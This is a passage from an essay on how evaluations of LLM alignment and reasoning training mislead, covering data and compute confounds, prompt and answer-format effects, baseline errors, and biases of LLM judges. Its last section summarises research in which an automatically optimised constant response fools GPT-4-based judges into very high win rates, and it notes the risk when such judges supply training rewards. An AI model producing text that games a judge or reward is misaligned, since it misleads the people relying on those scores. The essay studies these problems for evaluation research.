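A comparison with equal tuning budgets also needs a wide enough search range, which Spangher and colleagues' comparison probably lacked. The simplest remedy is to extend the range whenever the best setting is at its edge.

### Data, algorithm and reward model measured separately

Even with correct code and equal tuning, a new method may be trained on better data than its baseline. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of data and method by starting from one checkpoint and changing one part of the recipe at a time. The checkpoint, Tülu 2 13B, is a version of Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It averaged 56.8 across evaluations of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

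| What changed | What stayed the same | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 preference datasets | DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| DPO or PPO | Each of five datasets | PPO ahead by 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Size and data of the reward model | PPO and its prompts | 61.6 to 62.8 |

The choice of dataset changed scores by up to 9.5 points, while switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 on average. The comparison is a little uneven because 14 datasets are likely to produce a wider range of scores than two algorithms. But even among the five datasets in the second row, DPO's score varied by 6.3 points.

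Averages across datasets can also mislead. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO improved safety by 2.3 points over DPO on average. The gain comes from one dataset of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, on which DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse on average. The starting checkpoint scored 91.8, so both methods lowered safety on the Chatbot Arena data. PPO's average advantage therefore reflects a smaller loss of safety on one unsuitable dataset rather than a general improvement.

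These models are from 2024, and effect sizes may differ for newer ones. The design is still useful, though it leaves compute unequal. PPO and DPO used the same preference data, but PPO also trained a reward model and learned from responses it generated during training.

Geng and colleagues show that weaker models can supply good preference data. They repeated the preference stage of Tülu 3, an open recipe for Llama 3.1 8B, from the same SFT checkpoint and with the same prompts. In the original data, the preferred responses came from a pool that included models of around 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o graded the responses at a cost of about $10,000. In the replacement data, the preferred response always came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no grading. The checkpoint averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before this stage,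 63.0 after DPO on the original data and 63.4 after DPO on the replacement data.

The 0.4-point lead is too small to show that the cheap data are better, but it does show that the quality of the preferred response is a poor predictor of a pair's value. Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Scores after DPO rose as the quality gap between the two responses widened to about 0.55, then levelled off. Training on two datasets that paired preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from slightly smaller models made the checkpoint worse. Two papers that both use "GPT-4-quality" responses for training could therefore have very different data if their rejected responses differ.

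SFT data can matter just as much. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B models trained on different SFT datasets with the same training settings. The average over 14 benchmarks was 47.7 with Orca, 50.3 with Tulu, 51.4 with SmolTalk and 51.6 with TuluTalk, the team's own selection from Tulu and SmolTalk. On TruthfulQA, SmolTalk scored 55.7 and Tulu 46.4. A truthfulness method that started from the SmolTalk model could seem about 9 points better than one that started from the Tulu model, even though both models share the same base.

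TuluTalk's lead of 0.2 points over SmolTalk is weaker evidence. The results have no error bars, and each of the ten models in the table has the same score on GPQA as on MuSR, so one row is probably a copying mistake. TuluTalk does match SmolTalk with 27% fewer examples.

### Matching how much each method learns from

Two methods trained on the same prompts can still learn from unequal amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, a model might write eight responses to every problem and learn from all of them, while SFT uses one solution per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this difference explains a common finding that reinforcement learning on mathematics also improves other skills and SFT doesn't (*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, 2026).

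One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on 12 tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, did worse. SFT improved a great deal when it had as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It did about as well as reinforcement learning when the total number of responses was matched, at about 138,000 including wrong ones.

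Two details limit this result. The best SFT data came mostly from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so SFT was partly copying that model and couldn't replace reinforcement learning. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B, SFT on responses from a separate, stronger model averaged 39.7, compared with 42.5 for reinforcement learning. The best mixture of the two sources reached 42.6.

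A formatting problem may also have affected the averages. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.7 after reinforcement learning and 1.1 after SFT on the stronger model's solutions. Random guessing would score about 10, so the marking program probably failed to find many of the SFT model's answers. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two averages.

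### Control arms for data, compute and distance

Training with random rewards tests whether the model learned anything from the real reward, and a prompt-only baseline tests whether training was needed. Neither shows whether the compared methods had equal data or compute, so a comparison needs other controls for those.

For preference optimisation, the most useful baseline is continued SFT on the preferred responses. It starts from the same checkpoint as the preference method and uses the same prompts and preferred responses, but leaves out the rejected ones. If the preference method does no better than this baseline, its gain may come from extra training on good examples rather than from comparing responses.

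Geng and colleagues used this control in a simple experiment on the number of bold headings a model writes. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

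SFT moved the model towards the SFT examples, while DPO moved it far past them. The run in the last row used the DPO loss and the extra training, but its data had no difference in headings for the model to learn. The number hardly changed in that run, so the preference for headings caused the increase under DPO.

The SFT control is informative only if its training examples are good enough for SFT. When the preferred responses are worse than the model's own, SFT will probably make the model worse, so the control is easy to beat. The control is harder to beat when the responses come from a stronger model, because SFT can then transfer the stronger model's abilities.

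Equal compute is a separate requirement. A common estimate is that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND arithmetic operations. If the model has to generate the tokens first, the total is 8ND. Limozin and colleagues used this rule to compare costs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | Operations (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 3.63 |
| LUFFY | 6.65 |
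| ReLIFT | 8.76 |

The 50-step version scored 55.6, still above SRFT's 53.2. It is better evidence for the old pipeline than the 57.0 result, which used 500 steps. By the same rule, 500 steps would bring the total to roughly 14 × 10¹⁹ operations, about twice LUFFY's. A full account would also include the compute used to create the data and search for settings. In the Tülu 3 experiment, for example, generating the low-compute preference pairs took about 6% of the compute that the original responses needed.

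Best-of-n sampling tests how much a reward model can improve responses without changing the language model's weights. The starting checkpoint generates n responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward model score is selected. If PPO with the same reward model does no better, the training has mainly reduced the compute needed to get a good response. That reduction can still justify the training, since best-of-n has to generate n responses for every prompt.

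Ivison and colleagues used best-of-n to find out why better reward models helped so little. Best-of-n improved on the SFT model by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. After PPO, however, the larger reward model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger reward model was clearly better at choosing responses, but using it in PPO improved the chat model only slightly. The best-of-n and PPO scores cover different sets of tests, so comparing them doesn't show which approach is better.

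Finally, one method may score higher because it moved the model further from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π and π_ref have the same meaning as in the DPO loss, and the average is over responses y written by the trained model. PPO and DPO both have a setting β that limits this distance, but matching β doesn't match how far the models move.

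A fairer test is to train each method at several penalty strengths and plot each resulting model's score against its KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose a new method wins 60% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 20 and DPO wins 55% at 5. If DPO also reaches 60% when a weaker penalty lets it move to 20, the new loss has no advantage at that divergence. If the new method scores higher at every divergence, a weaker penalty can't explain its gain. Best-of-n can go on the same plot because its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

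A large KL distance isn't bad in itself, since a model may have to change a lot to stop giving dangerous answers. KL also adds up over the tokens in a response, so a method that makes responses longer can seem to have changed the model more even if the KL per token is the same. Reporting the distance per token as well as per response makes this visible.

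## Prompts, decoding settings and answer extraction

Even when researchers give two methods equal data, tuning and compute, the scores depend on the wording of the prompt, the decoding settings and the program that finds the answer in each response. If these choices suit the trained model better than its starting checkpoint, training can seem to add knowledge or skill when the model has mostly learned to write answers in the form the test expects. Most measurements of this effect come from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. One study has measured it for truthfulness, but the mathematics results don't show how large it is in tests of values or safety.

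### How a fixed model's score changes

A language model gives every possible next token i a number z_i, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures raise the chance of picking less likely tokens. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

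*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks without changing their weights. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and varying top-p moved it by up to 8. Repeating a test with a new random seed, which affects only token sampling and not training, also changed the score by up to 15 points. The swings were largest on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points.

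Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 average by up to 8 points. Some of this is probably chance. With ten runs per cluster and the usual variation between runs, the five averages would typically span about 4 points even if the hardware had no effect.

A limit on output length lowers the score by cutting off long answers before the model reaches its conclusion. The papers in Hochlehnert and colleagues' survey used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Scores also depend on the chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Chat models were trained with these markers and score lower without them, but the Qwen2.5-Math base models may do better with no template. Using the same template for a base model and the model trained from it can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

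The prompt can change which method scores higher. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models*, compared ways of decoding from diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between the method rankings from two prompt templates averaged about 0.5, so two templates agreed on the order of roughly three in four pairs of methods. Many gaps between methods were under 1 point, so chance explains some of the reordering. A larger gap was more stable, with one fast method scoring 2 to 5 points below standard decoding on all six templates. Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped the fast methods more than the standard one.

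### Training that teaches the test's format

After a model responds, a program has to find the answer in its text. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, measured how much this step matters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with RLVR and asked it to write its final answer after four hash signs. Their strict scoring counted only an answer in that position, while lenient scoring used the last number in the response if strict scoring found nothing.

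| Prompt | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| Reworded | 54.4 | 74.5 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| One example added | 55.5 | 72.3 | 16.8 | 3.6 |

Training seems to add 64 points with the default prompt, but rewording the prompt alone adds 43, and the lenient scores show that the model could already solve most problems before training. When the team rewarded correct answers without requiring the hash signs, the average strict gain over three training seeds fell from 62.7 points to 7.3.

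Lenient scoring also produces errors, so independent annotators checked a sample of responses by hand. They estimated the real gain at 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how they counted unclear answers. The sample was too small to show that the model had improved at all, but it confirmed that most of the gain under strict scoring came from the format.

A learned format can also make a model look worse. The same team trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put its answers in a LaTeX box, which mathematics benchmarks often ask for, then asked it to use the hash signs instead. Before training, 95% of its responses followed that request. After training, the share was 35 to 74 percentage points lower in four of five runs and 2.5 points higher in the fifth. A test that looked only for the hash signs would then count many correct answers as wrong.

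Answer format can also make a skill seem to carry over to new subjects. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested released 7-billion-parameter models, trained in mathematics through RLVR, on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. On one science question, the base model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that extracts only boxed answers would miss the base model's answer.

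On 500 such science questions, that kind of program measured a gain of 30.6 points from training. Lyu's own program, which accepted a clearly stated answer in either form, measured a gain of 9.8 points from the same responses. A third program, which also looked for option letters in the text, measured 1.0 point. Across four pairs of base and trained models, the programs copied from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points, and 82% of that gain disappeared when Lyu's program scored the responses. When language models independently read the responses, the estimated share was 77%.

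Lyu generated new responses with different prompts, so these figures don't estimate how wrong published results are. They also depend on the models. For one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, only about 2% of the gain came from the format, because the base model already boxed its answers when told to and the trained model rarely did so without that instruction.

Reinforcement learning can teach more than format if it continues long enough. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a small Qwen model's internal features during training on mathematics. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in features for formatting and layout. Accuracy scored without regard to answer format changed much less in those steps. But when the team continued for 2,000 steps after training had seemed to level off,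 accuracy scored this way rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

### Starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers

If a test setup understates the starting model's ability, every gain measured from that start is too large. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting models' scores in seven popular papers with Qwen's official figures and with standardised evaluations such as Hochlehnert and colleagues'. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in the other evaluations.

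Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, temperatures, output limits and answer extraction could produce many of the same gains without any training. They acknowledge that their comparison is unfair in one respect, because Qwen's official tests put worked examples in the prompt, while some of the papers tested their trained models without examples. They respond that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt.

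The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' experiments with broken rewards started from a score of 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Two other reinforcement learning projects, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, also reported about 64%. The choice of starting score changes the apparent gains a great deal:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4 | Gain from 64.3 |
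|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong label | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format only | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

As a reader of the essay pointed out, the last column subtracts a score measured in one setup from a score measured in another. A better setup might add the same 15 points to every model's score, and then the gains from training would be as large as Shao and colleagues reported. Or it might raise only the starting model's score, and then the last column would be about right.

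Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting every model in one setup would be best, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained checkpoints hadn't been released. The reader settled on the weaker conclusion that the papers give too little evidence for confidence in their claims, not that the claims are false. The essay's summary similarly describes the size of the improvements as unclear.

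Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. In the setup where the base model scored 64.3%, these models scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reported for correct rewards. If the better setup added 15 points to every model's score, we would expect the trained models to score above 90%. The better setup therefore probably helps mainly the base model, and correct rewards probably add about 12 to 15 points on this benchmark. However, the training runs differed, and none of the three retested models was trained with random rewards.

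The starting score matters when judging whether random rewards improve Qwen beyond what a better prompt could do. Shao and colleagues found that telling the untrained model to begin with Python raised its score to 64.4%, which suggests that a prompt alone can help a lot.

### What a standardised re-evaluation left standing

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested many published models in one setup, with settings tuned for each model. One group of models came from applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already trained on responses from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The AIME scores are averages over ten runs and the MATH-500 scores over three.

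| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

Open-RS3's developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also retested the model in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and got 30.9%, so two teams failed to reproduce the original score. Their other retests show that published scores can also be too low. One Nemotron model scored 8.7 points below its reported result on the Minerva benchmark but 6.4 points above it on AMC 2023.

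Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust gains over this starting checkpoint, and describe FastCuRL's gains as modest and partly specific to older tests. The scores support a less sharp distinction, since the two models are almost level on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 and differ by 3.3 points, or one question, on AIME 2025.

Gains from reinforcement learning persisted better on retesting when training began from a base model. All three retested models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved clearly on MATH-500 and two other benchmarks, though their gains on AIME 2024 mostly did not carry over to AIME 2025. Qwen's instruction-tuned version still scored higher on MATH-500, at 82.9%. The exception was Open Reasoner Zero, built on the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B, which beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on five of six benchmarks.

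SFT on written-out reasoning from stronger models also produced large gains. OpenThinker reached 88.3% on MATH-500, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned model it started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues take such results as a sign that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. But these SFT models learned from a much stronger model's responses, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own attempts, so both the data and the method differed.

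### A truthfulness gain that disappeared

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) examines methods that change how a model chooses words without changing its weights. One of them, TRACE-LD, is a small trained adapter network that adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens. Sun applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured the share of TruthfulQA answers that a judge considered both true and informative.

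With common evaluation practices, the adapter appeared to add 7.5 points. Sun then applied six controls: training on data unrelated to the test, using several judges, comparing the adapter with simple decoding changes, checking for effects of answer length and refusals, calculating confidence intervals, and repeating the evaluation with new seeds. With these controls, the adapter lowered the score by 2.0 points across all 817 questions.

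Most of the change came when Sun replaced the training data. The first adapter was trained on TruthfulQA itself, with an overlap of about 27% between its training and test questions. An adapter trained on a different dataset gained only 1.0 point on 100 questions and lost points on the full set. The fall from +7.5 to −2.0 therefore combines a change in training with changes in evaluation. Sun says the overlap inflated the first result, but in another experiment in the study, an adapter trained with 27% overlap lost 1.5 points. Sun doesn't explain this conflict.

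Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3, which requires no training, did at least as well as the adapter. It added 2.0 points on the 100 questions and 1.0 on the full set. Neither gain is distinguishable from chance, but there is little reason to adopt a new method that doesn't outperform a temperature change.

The result also depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Ordinary answers | With the adapter | Change |
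|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, default instructions | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama 70B, detailed grading instructions | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen 235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

The difference between −3 and −21 is far larger than the gain in dispute. Sun had no human labels to check the judges against, so the difference doesn't show that the harsher judge was right.

Sample size limits what the study can establish. Sun reports 4.8 points as the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting, but says in one place that this applies to the full test and in another that it applies to a sample of 200 questions. The published confidence interval on the full test, from −4.9 to +1.1 points, implies a smallest detectable effect of about 4.3 points, so 4.8 fits the full test much better. For 200 questions it would be nearly 9 points, and for 100 questions about 12. The main table compares 11 methods on only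 100 questions. In that table, asking the model to criticise and revise its answer added 12.0 points, compared with 3.1 on the full test.

So the loss of 2.0 points doesn't show that the adapter makes the model less truthful, and a gain of up to about 1 point remains plausible. The result may not apply to other models, since the same kind of adapter on Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.9 points above ordinary decoding on TruthfulQA. The study also used its own versions of some older methods, which had shown large gains on base models and may still work on them.

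The strongest competitor was a prompt-only baseline, in which researchers give the starting checkpoint better instructions without changing its weights. Asking Llama to reason before answering raised its score from 61% to 73% on 200 questions. A version that asked for brief reasoning and a short answer reached 75%, with responses less than half as long as the ordinary ones, so longer answers can't explain the gain. On Qwen, however, the reasoning prompt lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.6 points, so researchers need to test the prompt on each model.

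The InstructGPT evaluation also included GPT-3 with a good prompt as a baseline. The prompt narrowed InstructGPT's lead, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT in most comparisons.

### Common settings or each model's best

A paper should score the starting checkpoint and the trained model with the same questions, prompt, template, decoding settings, output limit, number of attempts and answer extraction, on the same hardware. Copying a starting score from another paper breaks this rule, even if the score is correct. Tu and colleagues point out that the number of attempts is easy to overlook. If the trained model gets many attempts at each problem and the starting model gets one, some of the gap between their scores comes from the extra attempts.

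An identical procedure can still favour one model. Chang and colleagues used the same default prompt and strict scoring before and after training, yet most of the 64-point gain came from the format. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. Write A(e) for the trained model's score with evaluation settings e, and B(e) for the starting checkpoint's score. The two approaches measure

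common settings: A(e) − B(e)

best settings: max over e of A(e) − max over e of B(e)

A comparison with common settings measures how much training changes the score for someone who will use exactly those settings. The format may matter to that person. If another program has to read the answers, a model that reliably puts them in the right place is more useful, even if training added no knowledge.

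Comparing models at their own best settings measures how much training adds beyond what a better prompt or temperature could achieve, so it is the better test of a claim that a method improved reasoning or truthfulness. In the GSM8K experiment, using the best of the three prompts for each model reduces the strict gain from 64.3 points to 19.9, and lenient scoring reduces it to 4.6. None of these numbers is the true gain, because they measure different things.

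Searching for the best settings can favor the model that gets more tuning, so researchers need to search equally hard for both models and choose the settings on questions outside the test set. They also have to decide which changes count as settings. A new temperature clearly does, but a long prompt with worked solutions may not, because it gives the model new information.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, train every model on the test's format before scoring it. They apply reinforcement learning first to one question with a known answer, then to the test questions themselves, using the model's most common answer to each as the label. In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After this extra training, the gap almost disappeared, though models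 trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses kept a lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the base model can catch up with a little more training. That extra training is a form of RLVR, and Shao and colleagues raised the same base model's MATH-500 score by 27.1 points using majority-vote rewards alone. If the original methods taught real skills, the extra training might teach the base model the same ones. The experiment measures how well each model can perform after adapting to the test, rather than how well it performs with its best prompt.

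Others can check a comparison only if the researchers release the necessary materials. With the saved responses, anyone can try a different answer-extraction program on an ordinary laptop, as Lyu did. Trying a different prompt, temperature or output limit also requires the trained checkpoint.

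## Judges that favour length, style or related models

Most comparisons of preference optimisation methods rely on a judge for their main result. A judge may favour longer responses, certain formatting or text that resembles its own. A method that encourages these traits can then raise its win rate without giving people better responses.

### From verdicts to a win rate

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares each tested response with a reference response that it generated itself, and gives a probability that the tested response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Readers compare two alignment methods by their win rates against the reference, since the test never compares the methods' responses directly.

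If M is the new method and N the old one, then roughly

judged gap = (quality of M − quality of N) + (bias towards M − bias towards N)

A judge that favours long responses inflates M's apparent gain over N if M writes longer responses, but it does little harm if both write equally long ones, because the bonus cancels. A small bias can therefore distort the comparison more than a large one if the methods differ more in the feature that the small bias rewards.

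A judge's preference can also depend on whether it grades responses singly or compares them in pairs. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that Llama 3.1 70B's grades conflicted with its pairwise verdicts for 23.3% of pairs. In 15.2% of small groups of responses, the pairwise verdicts themselves were inconsistent, for instance because A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. So a method could lead on MT-Bench, which uses grades, and trail on AlpacaEval, which uses comparisons, even with the same judge.

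### The order of the responses

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, showed GPT-4o each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. Its choice changed for 58.3% of AlpacaEval pairs and 50.7% of Arena-Hard pairs. Some pairs were probably too close to call, but guessing can't explain the 58.3% figure, because random choices would change in only half of the pairs. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, make the same argument about judges from four older open-weight families, which reversed 55.4% of their verdicts overall, with the Gemma judge reversing 78.8%.

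Newer judges vary widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between 2024 and early 2026 on MT-Bench responses. The share of wins that went to the response shown first differed from 50% by 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when the team repeated the test, so repeatability doesn't rule out bias.

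A judge's position bias can also vary by task. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split between the first and second responses. On a set of summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs for which the model's choice depended on the order. The model picked the second response in both orders for 794 of these pairs and the first response in both orders for only one.

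The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This stops position from favouring either method, but it also shrinks the gap between them. Suppose position alone decides half of all pairs, and on the other half M wins 60% and N wins 50%. Each method gets half credit for the pairs that position decides, so the reported win rates are 55% and 50%. M still leads, but a 5-point gap is harder to distinguish from chance than a 10-point one.

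### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% on AlpacaEval 2 by definition, because it also supplies the reference responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed one sentence of the model's prompt. It won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. A training method that only taught a model to write at length could produce a similar gain.

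Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model m and the reference model b wrote equally long responses. It has three steps.

1. Collect the judge's preference and the length of both responses for every prompt x.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the preference:

   P(m wins on x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (length_m − length_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

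3. Set the length term to zero, predict the preference for every prompt again, and average:

   corrected win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The logistic function (σ in the DPO loss) turns the sum into a probability. The θ term is the overall difference between the two models. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects this model's results. The tanh function levels off, so an extra paragraph has less effect when the response is already much longer than the reference. The last term accounts for prompt difficulty, γ_x, because a model may do relatively better on easy prompts or on hard ones.

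As an invented example, suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's responses are always one standard deviation longer than the reference. If we ignore prompt difficulty, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. Adding this to −0.4 gives 0.21, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the corrected win rate is 40%.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each prompt once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other terms for each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change older scores. They also penalise large values of φ, because otherwise someone could shorten a model's weak responses and the regression would attribute their losses to length. With GPT-4 responses altered in this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%. The corrected rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

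The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range across the three prompts to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for that increase is suggestive (p = 0.07). A high correlation across models of very different quality is also weak evidence that the test can rank two methods a point apart on the same base model.

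When gaps are this small, the correction can determine which method wins. When Gorbatovski and colleagues first split ORPO into two stages, its preference term beat DPO only on the corrected win rate.

Length may affect newer judges less. Norman and colleagues found correlations of about 0.01 or less between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. But they used one set of instructions and one set of responses, and a correlation near zero could hide a bias towards length if the longer responses were worse. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) still found a length bias in three of four judges. Judges may also use length as a shortcut when rating other qualities. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for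 people's ratings.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

People favour some styles too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an adjustment for Chatbot Arena, which shows voters two responses side by side. The site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, a regression that gives each model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference in strengths. Style control adds terms for four features, which are response length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

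P(left model wins) = logistic( β_left − β_right + Σ_k g_k · z_k )

z_k = (feature k on the left − feature k on the right) / (feature k on the left + feature k on the right)

The regression uses a rescaled version of z_k, and g_k is the estimated effect of feature k. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 when the responses have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The site ranks models by β alone, which amounts to setting every style difference to zero. Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, which estimates a separate length effect for each model, this one assumes that style has the same effect for every model.

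Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When the team left out length, the effect of lists rose to 0.111, probably because long responses tend to contain more lists. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

### When length is part of the improvement

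A model may write longer responses after training because it now includes steps or necessary warnings that it used to omit. Setting the length term to zero then removes part of a real improvement. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that written-out reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what a judge rewards into "desirability", such as correctness and lack of toxicity, and the amount of information, which grows with length. Its experiments suggest that length affects verdicts through the information it adds.

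The raw win rate includes the effects of everything the method changed, while the corrected one estimates what the win rate would have been if length had stayed the same. The regression behind that estimate has to extrapolate if a model's responses are nearly always longer than the reference. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes comparing each response with a reference of similar length instead, which needs less extrapolation but still leaves out any benefit of writing more.

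It is hard to tell how much of a judge's preference for longer responses reflects their quality. When Dubois and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 for concise, ordinary and detailed responses, its length-corrected win rates were 18.2%, 25.3% and 30.3%. The short responses may have left out useful information, or the correction may have removed only part of the judge's bias. Their table has no human ratings to settle this.

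A paper can report both win rates and add a baseline that uses only a prompt to get the starting checkpoint to write in more detail. If the new method still wins when the two models' responses are similar in length, length alone can't explain its lead.

### A constant answer with a high win rate

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that ignored the prompt and always returned the same uninformative text. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it reached a corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

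Constant responses that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text interfered with how the judge read the comparison, and the team improved it through an automated search that used GPT-4's verdicts. Before that search, length control raised the text's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%, because the regression adjusted upward for its short length.

An ordinary alignment method is unlikely to produce such text by accident, so the experiment doesn't show that published win rates are inflated. The risk is greater when the judge also provides the training reward, because reinforcement learning optimises for whatever text scores well. Reading a few dozen responses would expose a case this crude.

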